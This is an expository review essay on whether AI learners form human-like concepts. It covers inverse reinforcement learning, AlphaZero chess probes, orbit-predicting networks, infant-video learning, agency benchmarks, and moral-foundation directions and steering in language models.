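Differences in concepts can matter more when a learner tries to work out what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes a person's actions and infers which rewards would explain them. It usually assumes that the person understands the situation the same way it does. Rane and colleagues illustrate the danger with someone standing in a bike lane without realising it. A learner that assumes the person knows about the lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

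In another of their examples, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through a building that is unlocked, but Alice thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer can allow for this by inferring her preference R and her understanding of the situation C together:

P(R, C | route) ∝ P(route | R, C) × P(R, C)

Suppose Alice chooses between a bakery and a fast-food restaurant, and picks her favourite 95 per cent of the time when she thinks she can reach both. On two days the building is between her and the bakery, and she goes to the restaurant. On the third day the bakery is in plain view and she goes there. An observer who starts with no opinion about her tastes and assumes she knows the building is unlocked will be 95 per cent sure that she prefers the restaurant. If the observer instead starts with even odds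 that she doesn't know, the observer will be 91 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery, because ignorance would explain both visits to the restaurant.

Rane and colleagues tested the two approaches in simulated mazes where some blocks had notches that could be walked through. In the hardest case, a walker who treated these blocks as solid could reach her preferred goal in only one of three mazes. A learner that inferred only her rewards was confidently wrong about which goal she preferred, while one that also inferred her understanding got it right. Seventy per cent of the 100 people who watched the same routes also got it right, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the easier cases.

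They also give an upper limit on how much the learner's performance can suffer if it ignores the person's understanding:

loss ≤ [γ / (1 − γ)²] × R_max × D

Here R_max is the size of the largest reward, and D is the greatest mismatch between what an action really leads to and what the person thinks it does. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is higher when later rewards matter more. The term in brackets is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can do much more harm when the learner plans far ahead.

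Rane and colleagues conclude that learners need to align their concepts with ours before they can align their values. Their experiment supports a somewhat weaker claim. The successful learner represented the notches as passable and allowed for the possibility that the walker did not know this. It had to represent her view of the maze but did not have to share it. The researchers had also specified which feature she might overlook. Outside a maze, a learner would encounter many features that people might or might not notice, and it would probably find the relevant ones more easily if its concepts were similar to ours.

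### Do human-like concepts make values easier to learn?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a learner benefits from grouping actions as people do. If a household robot were scolded for stealing sweets, and it treated stealing coins as similar, it could avoid stealing coins without first trying it. If it grouped actions differently, it might have to learn about each kind of theft separately.

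Wynn and colleagues began with a simulation of 50 actions, each with a random moral score m between −3 and 3. They set the similarity of actions i and j to 6 − |mᵢ − mⱼ| and gave the learner a table of these similarities. To corrupt the table, they replaced some of the scores with random ones before calculating it. The more they corrupted it, the lower the learner's average score and the more immoral actions it took. Beyond a certain point, it did worse than a learner that ignored similarity. These results are unsurprising, since the researchers calculated the similarities from the moral scores the learner was trying to predict.

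The experiment with human data was a better test because the researchers collected similarity and value ratings separately. It used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. One group of 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty. The researchers also obtained a similarity table from each of 20 language models. Correlations between these tables and the human similarity table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest.

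A simple learning program then used each model's table to predict how people would rate an action from their ratings of similar actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions and received the average human rating for that action, with slight noise added. It practised on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Wynn and colleagues measured whether programs with more human-like tables chose actions that people rated more highly.

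| Quality | Correlation during practice | Correlation on new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

For most qualities, a human-like table helped more with new actions than during practice. The part of the table comparing practised actions with new ones mattered most, and the correlation for fairness rose to 0.57 when calculated on that part alone. Difficulty was the exception, and Wynn and colleagues suggest this is because what counts as difficult depends too much on each person's abilities for a shared table to help.

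The results for safety were less consistent. On new actions, programs with more human-like tables chose fewer actions rated below 50 for every quality except difficulty. But during practice, they chose slightly more such actions for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Most of these extra choices were rated just below 50, and the programs chose far fewer of the worst actions.

To check whether any orderly table would work, the researchers also made one that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were of similar length. On new actions, a program with this table averaged 52 for morality and made about 438 choices rated below 50. With the human table, it averaged 71 and made about 18 such choices.

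The pattern was much weaker when nine chatbots played the game directly, with a correlation of only 0.10 between human-like similarity and average score. Most of them chose fewer than one immoral action on average, so they had little room to improve. They had probably learned people's moral judgements in training. The game's results therefore apply more to learners that still have to discover what people value than to current chatbots.

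The human ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all the actions came from one collection of examples about justice. When rating how similar two actions were, people may also have considered whether the actions were wrong, in which case the table of human similarity ratings already contained some of the answers. The researchers rewarded the program for choosing actions that people rated highly, so it did not need any values of its own. A human-like sense of similarity would be just as useful to a learner that predicted people's values in order to exploit them.

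## What concepts form without human examples?

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. Its developers gave it the rules, and it played against itself until it was stronger than any person. A network that learns only from the positions of planets, or only from unlabelled video, also has no human examples of concepts to copy, whereas a language model may have copied its concept of fairness from human writing. If learners without such examples form human concepts, the cause must lie in the world, the task or the learner's design. These learners provide the cleanest available test of convergence, although people still choose what to train them on.

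### Chess learned by self-play

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead. The network then trains on the moves the search rated highest and on how the games ended.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched this network for human chess concepts. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates positions using rules people wrote by hand. The researchers added 116 more, such as forks and pins. They calculated the value of each concept in about 100,000 positions from recorded human games, then trained probes to predict those values from the network's activity after each of its 20 layers.

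The measure of the probes' accuracy was r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For probes predicting Stockfish's overall score, r² was very low early in training but passed 0.75 by step 64,000 of 1,000,000. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and did so better in deeper layers.

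Chess beginners learn that a knight is worth about three pawns and a rook about five. McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the difference between the two players' counts of each piece. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights had settled near the conventional values. The network learned piece values first, and king safety and piece mobility later. Before seeing these measurements, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between successive versions of the program and described a similar progression.

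The probes did poorly on several concepts involving pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The method may be partly responsible, because each probe could draw on only a small part of the network's activity, and a position usually has more pawns than other pieces. Accuracy on some other concepts, including threats, peaked in an early layer and then fell, so the network may use them as intermediate steps. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a different chess network. Accuracy on human concepts such as control of the centre was as high as 85 per cent in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers.

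When McGrath and colleagues retrained AlphaZero from a new random start, its concepts developed in much the same way, but its choice of openings could differ. In a standard opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. AlphaZero gave a probability of 86 to 93 per cent to a knight move in two of four training runs, and to a pawn move in the other two. Self-play corrects a program that misjudges the value of a rook, because the mistake loses games, but it provides no basis for favouring one of two equally good moves.

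A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They took positions where AlphaZero's search had chosen one line of play over a plausible but worse one. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity that separated the two lines at every move t:

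v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the better line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of the worse one. Each direction that met this condition might represent a concept that had guided the choice.

Because many candidates could be noise, the researchers checked whether each one could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the candidate, then tested whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also dropped candidates that the network's activity on human games explained just as well as its activity on AlphaZero's own games did. That removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original candidates.

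Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles of the same kinds. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. With only four players, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and practice may account for some of the improvement. Still, self-play seems to have produced ideas that human players had missed but experts could learn. The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded every concept they could not teach to another version of AlphaZero.

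### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict planetary positions using elliptical orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained those orbits by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's concept of that force. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in solar systems it had not seen almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

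A learner's inductive bias affects how it generalises from a little data, so the researchers tested for it by training the network further on 100 small new tasks. The right answers depended only on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are enough to predict an orbit under Newtonian mechanics. A learner that organised orbits by these quantities would give similar answers whenever the quantities were similar. This network often gave similar answers for very different orbits, and different answers for very similar ones.

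Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law says that

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance has no effect. Four other samples produced four other formulas, none of them Newton's. When a learner received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The strange formulas are probably not laws that the network computes. A search for a formula has to return something, even when no simple law fits.

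In the same study, researchers trained networks on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where different sequences can lead to the same board. They then assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks on a few examples and tested them on other sequences. A network that had learned the concept of a board should give the same answer for any two sequences that end in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one. Four other architectures improved on this measure with training, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart.

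The networks seemed to treat different boards as the same when they allowed the same next moves. When one network had to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right. Training had rewarded it for predicting moves, and it had learned as much about the board as that required.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially given each bin an unrelated list of numbers. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly, since a probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could not work out distances or forces.

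Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain coordinates, added noise during training so the networks would learn to correct errors, and varied how many past positions the networks could use.

| Past positions visible | R² of probe for force | R² of probe for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions represented the shape of the orbit, as Kepler had, while the network given two represented the force, as Newton had. The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, so a reward for prediction alone would have favoured Kepler's concept over Newton's.

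This shows that an ordinary transformer can come to represent gravitational force, but it needed help from researchers who already knew the physics. Liu and colleagues tried a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's equations require only two. Every orbit in their data had the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. They also measured what a probe could read from the network, not how the network generalised to new tasks, so it might still fail the test that Vafa and colleagues devised. Earlier successes needed even more help. For example, Lemos and others, whose 2023 work Vafa and colleagues cite, recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

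Even a learner that looks for a conserved quantity may not find the one physicists use. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compute a number that, like energy, stays constant along each trajectory but varies between trajectories. For thrown objects, the network's number matched energy moderately well (an R² of 0.71), but for a pendulum and a spring the R² was below 0.001. Any function of energy is also constant when energy is, but many such functions would have a low R², which here measures how well a straight line fits. A small extra reward for matching the true energy at the start of each trajectory raised the R² to at least 0.996 in all three systems. The data alone did not determine which conserved quantity the network would learn, just as data alone do not determine whether a learner forms the concept *green* or *grue*.

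### Video from infants' head cameras

In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) tested which everyday categories a learner can form without names. They trained networks on video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads, and found that the networks learned useful visual categories without labels.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained a separate network on recordings from each of three children, including about 200 hours from one child. The networks learned to represent different views of the same image in similar ways. They then used labelled pictures to test what these representations contained. Across nine tasks, the network trained on the 200 hours did about 70 per cent as well as one trained on all of ImageNet, while an untrained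 network did 19 per cent as well. The results for the other two children were similar.

Broad categories emerged most clearly. Dogs, birds, vehicles, musical instruments, food and clothing each tended to form a cluster in the network's representations, although it was trained without category labels. When the network had no good match for an elephant, it often retrieved other mammals. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) likewise found that networks trained without labels form coarse clusters that modestly match human categories.

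The networks were worse at finer distinctions. The nearest matches for a thatched roof included rolls of hay, which have a similar texture. A related network that filled in the missing half of a picture usually got an object's colour and rough outline right, but it drew unconvincing legs on a dog. The networks were also more sensitive to backgrounds than one trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner may need to see objects against many backgrounds before it can tell them apart from their surroundings. A camera that records the same few rooms for two years captures few backgrounds.

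More recently, *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) recovered the concept of a physical object from this kind of video. The researchers trained a network on 868 hours of recordings from 34 children. The network had to predict the rest of a frame from a tenth of it and the whole previous frame. To find an object, the researchers specified that one small patch of the picture had moved, checked what else the network predicted would move, and counted the parts that moved together as one object. This method was nearly as accurate as systems trained on object outlines drawn by people. It also resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents, since the motion of any part of a rigid object reveals the motion of the whole.

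The network could also compare the views from two cameras to judge which of two points was farther away, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. It made nearly perfect predictions in most tests of simple physical events, such as a hand moving an object that supports another. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. The tests did not cover object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, because that requires memory over more than two frames.

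The learner's design made a difference. The standard version of V-JEPA2, a video network that predicts abstract features of a scene instead of its pixels, also did nearly perfectly on the physical events, but the version trained on the children's recordings did not. The order of experience may matter too. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated infants' developing vision by starting with blurred, grey images and gradually adding detail and colour. This improved object recognition and depth perception.

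Children probably don't start from nothing either. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports that brain activity distinguishes categories of objects at two months, long before infants know the words. Both two months of seeing and biases present at birth could account for some of this. A network that learns categories without those biases shows only that the biases aren't necessary for learning those categories.

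### Rewards and human choices

The networks trained on chess, Othello and orbits learned distinctions that improved their scores, but often did not learn others that people consider more fundamental. If the reward caused this, changing it should change the concepts the networks learn, even if the world stays the same.

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained neural networks on simulated physical systems. A network trained to predict how a wave would move next carried little information about the wave's total energy (a probe's R² was 0.13). A network trained on a target that depended on energy carried almost all of it (0.99). The second network needed that information for its task, so the contrast is unsurprising, but the first network's low score shows that good prediction doesn't require a concept of energy.

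In a network that predicted a pendulum's motion, a probe could read the pendulum's energy perfectly. Yet when Liao and Cao replaced the energy information in one state with that from another, the network's predictions did not change accordingly (correlation −0.01). They then trained a new output on the same internal activity to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. The same replacement changed this output's predictions as expected (correlation 0.97). The information about force that Liu and colleagues found with their probes could likewise be present but unused.

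People influence a learner's concepts even when they supply no examples, because they set the rewards and choose what the learner observes. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* notes that the three children in the recordings used by Orhan and Lake each had a psychologist as their primary caregiver and wore the cameras for about two hours a week. The children also selected much of what the cameras recorded. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* found that networks learned better representations of objects when their training images followed toddlers' real eye movements than when they followed random ones. A network trained on such video benefits from a human sense of what is worth looking at, even though it has no human labels.

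The tests favour human concepts even more strongly. McGrath and colleagues looked for ideas from human chess, and Orhan and Lake looked for categories that already had English names. If a network had formed a useful category that people have no word for, these tests would have missed it. Schut and colleagues searched for unfamiliar concepts but kept only those that another version of AlphaZero could learn.

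None of these tasks gave a learner much reason to form the concept *fair*. In chess, one player's win is the other's loss, and planetary motion involves no sharing. Children's recordings show people taking turns and dividing food, but a network that predicts the next fraction of a second can do well by tracking hands and objects. A better test for social concepts would need learners whose success depends on dealing with one another.

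## Do models form concepts of agency, care and fairness?

A learner that deals with others has to predict what they will do. The concept of an agent, something that acts to reach a goal, helps with this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a thing as an agent is often the easiest way to predict what it will do. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* quotes his method, which he called the intentional stance. We assume that the thing is rational, then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

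In principle, someone could predict AlphaZero's next chess move by repeating every calculation in its network and search. Assuming that it wants to win takes much less work and is often enough to predict, for example, that it will capture an undefended queen. This method doesn't require believing that the thing has a mind. People watching Donald Duck chase two chipmunks away from his pancakes can tell what he is trying to do, even though they know he doesn't exist.

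Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict people by calculating the motion of every particle in their bodies. They wouldn't need the concept of an agent to make these predictions, but without it they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker could place an order with many different movements of the fingers or vocal cords, and all of them would have the same effect on the market. No real learner can calculate as the Martians do, so by Dennett's argument, any learner that lives among agents has a reason to form the concept.

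However, the concept of an agent would be too broad if it included everything we can easily predict by assuming it has a goal. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would count, because we can predict it well by supposing that it wants to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to argue for a narrower definition, in which agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same in a wider pipe, but a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

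Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Heading left gives 0.30, so the mouse should head right. But a clockwork toy that always headed right would do just as well. To tell them apart, an experimenter could put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and give both enough tries for any learning to show. Only the mouse would switch to heading left. Changing the ice so that the mouse slipped three times out of four would also work, because heading left would then be the best way to end up on the right.

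This test gives odd results for simple devices. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains a network by reward as an agent, but generally not the trained network, because its weights no longer change. A language model may be an exception, since it may adapt with the same weights when told that its actions now have different effects.

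*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that whether a system contains an agent can depend on which of two essentially equivalent causal diagrams a researcher draws. It proposes measuring goal-directedness by degree, according to how accurately one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal. On either account, the concept of agency is most useful when circumstances change, because a learner that always sees the same creature in the same surroundings can predict it by memorising its route.

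### Infants, networks and goals

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. They seem to have expected the hand to pursue an object rather than a place. The earlier reaches fitted both expectations, just as dividing coins equally after equal work fits both a rule of equal shares and a rule of shares by work done.

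*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned studies like this into animations that researchers can show to both infants and networks. Eight videos show a simple shape moving around a grid, and a ninth has one of two endings. The ending that makes sense if the shape is still pursuing its earlier goal looks less familiar than the other. Researchers measure an infant's surprise by how long the infant looks, and a network's by its largest error in predicting what happens next.

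Gandhi and colleagues trained three kinds of network on thousands of simpler episodes, all with sensible endings. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the network made the larger error on the senseless ending. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the agent should do | Predicts actions, ignores their order | Predicts actions, uses their order | Predicts video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
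| Follow its preferred object to a new place | 26 | 48 | 48 |
| Take an efficient path | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Take an efficient path only if it did so before | 74 | 57 | 50 |
| Go straight to the object if there is no barrier | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Fetch a key if a barrier blocks the object | 47 | 57 | 63 |

The network that scored 26 had learned to expect the agent at its usual location. The other two mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. All three handled efficient paths and unblocked objects well, but this doesn't show that they understood goals, because the rule "take the shortest route to an object" would produce the same answers.

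In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the videos to 11-month-olds. The infants looked longer at the senseless ending in only two of the six tasks, one where the agent went for a different object and one where a previously efficient agent took a needless detour. Both results appeared in two experiments, though the object result was only just statistically significant each time. The infants showed no reliable sign of expecting a newcomer to have its own preferences, or of being surprised when an agent fetched a key it didn't need. They may not have understood what the key did, since they had never handled one like it.

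The researchers also compared the pattern of surprise across all six tasks. The three networks differed from the infants by 0.30 to 0.49 on a standard measure of error, while a hypothetical network with no expectations would have differed by only 0.14. This comparison favors the hypothetical network, because the infants had no clear expectations in most tasks either. The result for objects is more informative, because the infants expected the agent to pursue the same object and none of the networks did.

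In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold found that a later system, a video transformer, matched the infants better, although an analysis of its errors raised doubts about it. Other researchers built the concept in. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a program that reasons explicitly about agents and their goals. In *AGENT* (2021), a similar set of tests, a program with built-in planning and physics generalised better than a network that had to learn both, but the program needed an accurate three-dimensional description of each scene. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites 2024 work that still found limits in how well neural networks attribute goals.

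The three original networks were tiny by the standards of late 2026 and learned only from these animations, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. But the failures do show that a learner can get good at predicting agents' movements without forming the concept of a goal. In 18,000 of the 28,000 training episodes, the agent had only one object to go to, so those episodes could not teach the networks that agents prefer some objects to others. Infants needed only eight videos per task, but they had already watched people for 11 months and had whatever biases they were born with.

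### Care, fairness and the moral foundations

It is harder to say whether a model's moral concepts match ours, because psychologists disagree about how to divide up human morality. According to moral foundations theory, our judgements draw on several distinct concerns, each of which helped our ancestors with a different problem. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. The theory groups care with fairness because both protect individuals, and it groups loyalty, authority and sanctity because they bind people into communities.

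Rival theories divide morality differently. According to the theory of dyadic morality, all moral judgements are based largely on perceived harm. Morality-as-cooperation derives seven moral domains from evolutionary game theory. Social domain theory mainly distinguishes moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions, such as table manners.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that studies of people tend to find several correlated moral dimensions, whose grouping varies between cultures. Some recent versions of moral foundations theory also split fairness into equality and proportionality. A model could therefore group moral concepts differently from the theory and still resemble many people.

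### Finding a direction for fairness

Yu and colleagues looked for the five usual foundations inside 14 open models, which were seven models before and after post-training. They started from a standard set of short scenarios and used another language model to expand it to about 200 per foundation, with people checking the results. They also wrote about 200 scenarios in which someone breaks a mere social convention. For each model and layer, they then calculated

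fairness direction = average activity on fairness scenarios − average activity on convention scenarios

and did the same for the other foundations. To test a direction, they gave the model posts from the website Reddit that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far the model's activity on each post pointed along it.

In all seven models tested before post-training, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher than those in a baseline group. These models had only learned to predict text, so developers cannot have introduced the distinctions in post-training.

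The separation was modest, however. In the median model, a random post about authority scores higher than a random baseline post about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate, and loyalty was the hardest, at 56 per cent. Yu and colleagues also took each result from the layer that separated the posts best, among those where the direction pointed the right way. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in an average of 33 per cent of layers before post-training.

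Post-training affected the models differently. It made care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, but weakened all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It also reduced the share of wrong-way layers in Llama-3.1-8B to 4 per cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rearranges moral distinctions that a model already has.

These results don't show how the directions relate to one another. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied this in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model without post-training. It used 32 sentence pairs for each of six foundations, including liberty. One sentence in each pair concerned the foundation, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. A probe learned to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, and its weights gave a direction.

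The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The six directions would be almost identical if the model only detected that a text was about morality, and nearly perpendicular if it represented the foundations as unrelated topics. The average cosine was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are mostly distinct but share a component.

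The method itself can easily produce such a component. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts, such as past tense, with one shared set of neutral sentences, the concepts' directions had an average cosine of 0.53. When each example had its own matched sentence, as in the moral test, the average fell to 0.013. The shared moral component is about 20 times what the matched-sentence method produces for unrelated concepts.

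It may still not be specifically moral, because sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also emotionally charged, and language models represent emotion concepts. Only one of the six control concepts, the sentiment of a sentence, was related to emotion, so the controls could not reveal a component that all emotional sentences share. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this possibility open.

Yu and colleagues argue that separate directions support theories with several moral foundations over theories that reduce morality to harm. This conclusion seems premature. A supporter of the harm theory can point to the component the directions share and explain their differences by the many ways of harming people. A network could also separate texts about cheating from texts about desecration because they use different words, even if people judged both by the harm involved.

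Reblitz-Richardson also used an algorithm to group a larger model's activity on moral sentences without labels. The groups barely matched the six foundations, with a best agreement of 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The model's activity contains enough information to tell the foundations apart, but the model doesn't organise moral sentences mainly by foundation.

### Does fairness belong with care?

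The theory predicts that the direction for fairness will be closer to care than to loyalty, authority or sanctity. In a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, the cosines for care and fairness were as follows.

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | – | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | 0.26 | – | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Fairness is slightly closer to loyalty and authority than to care. Across all six foundations, the average cosine similarity is about 0.265 within the two predicted groups and 0.26 between them, so grouping makes almost no difference to similarity in this layer.

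The formal test was too weak to exclude a small effect. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted grouping had a one in ten chance of fitting best by luck. Even that result would have missed the usual threshold of one in 20. The predicted grouping ranked no higher than fourth in any layer. The same test on a larger OLMo-2 model found no evidence for the grouping either.

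Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in other families of models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and loyalty and authority were close together in all 14. They suggest that both pretraining and post-training reward compliance, which might draw these foundations together. But the pattern was present in six of the seven models before post-training, so post-training cannot be the main cause. The pattern may also arise because people often write about fairness in connection with laws, courts and employers.

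Neither study shows that the models' grouping differs from that of people in general. People in some non-Western samples don't consistently link fairness with care either. To settle this, researchers would have to compare models' judgements with those of people from many cultures on the same cases.

The directions may also depend heavily on the texts used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on the larger OLMo-2 model with five standard scenarios for each foundation, then compared the resulting directions with those from the original sentences. The two fairness directions had a cosine of only 0.14, and the two authority directions 0.07. Directions for different foundations were more alike within the new scenarios, with an average cosine of at least 0.42. Five scenarios is a tiny sample, and using a single neutral baseline inflates the 0.42 figure. Even so, these results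 make it premature to assume that a model has a single fairness direction.

### What probes and steering can establish

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Yu and colleagues also tried steering. They added or subtracted each foundation's direction in the models' activity while the models rated their moral concerns on a five-point questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases (14 models, five foundations each), the rating for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of its direction and fell as they subtracted it.

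Steering can have a steady but small effect. In Mistral-7B, the fitted line implies that the strongest steering would change a rating by about 0.03 points before post-training and 0.5 points after it. The researchers also searched every layer and picked the one with the strongest response among those where a straight line fitted well, so the 68 successes mean that steering worked in at least one layer. They counted only the rating for the foundation they were steering, so the result doesn't show that adding the care direction left fairness ratings unchanged. This matters because Liga and colleagues found that the components that shifted models' verdicts on theft also shifted their verdicts on rudeness.

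Some of the effects extended beyond the questionnaire. When Yu and colleagues steered models away from authority and towards care, the models' answers to a separate questionnaire about values changed in the predicted direction in 76 per cent of cases, for example towards kindness and away from tradition. Answers to a question about political views changed as predicted in only four of 14 models.

The moral questionnaire has separate questions about equality and proportionality, but Yu and colleagues averaged the answers into a single fairness score. That score would rise if steering made a model favour either equal pay for everyone or more pay for harder work, so even a perfect result could not show which rule the model had learned.

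Neither method shows how a model decides that something is unfair. The directions in both studies separate texts about fairness from other texts, and neither team designed them to separate fair acts from unfair ones. If a model represented fairness only as a topic, like football or cookery, a probe would still find it. Adding the direction might then make the model rate fairness as more important in a questionnaire only because the topic had become more prominent.

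Some of Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. The features for care included physical suffering and emotional distress, which seem close to the concept. But the features for authority included mentions of national leaders and the founding of institutions, and one for fairness concerned corporate responsibility and business ethics. These sound more like newspaper topics. Steering with ten such features had a stronger effect than steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases, so influence on the questionnaire is not a reliable sign that a feature captures the concept.

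### Fairness, or talk about fairness?

A text-trained model might learn only which words go together, but the difference between that and learning the concept is less sharp for fairness than for physical concepts. Planets would stay in their orbits if nobody described them, whereas people create and maintain standards of fairness partly by talking, as when they complain, make excuses, appeal to precedent and agree on compromises. Leon Li and Michael Tomasello, whose work Yu and colleagues cite, argue that people use language to start, maintain, revise and coordinate moral norms. A model that can follow these exchanges and predict how they will go has learned much of what we mean by *fair*.

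People can also use the concept of fairness to criticise what others say, so we can test whether a learner has more than the vocabulary. Suppose a landlord writes to the tenants that the repair costs "have been allocated fairly", but in the attached list charges one tenant for a window that another broke. A model with the concept should infer that the wrong tenant is paying and will probably object, while a model that tracks only the language of fairness will classify the letter as reassuring.

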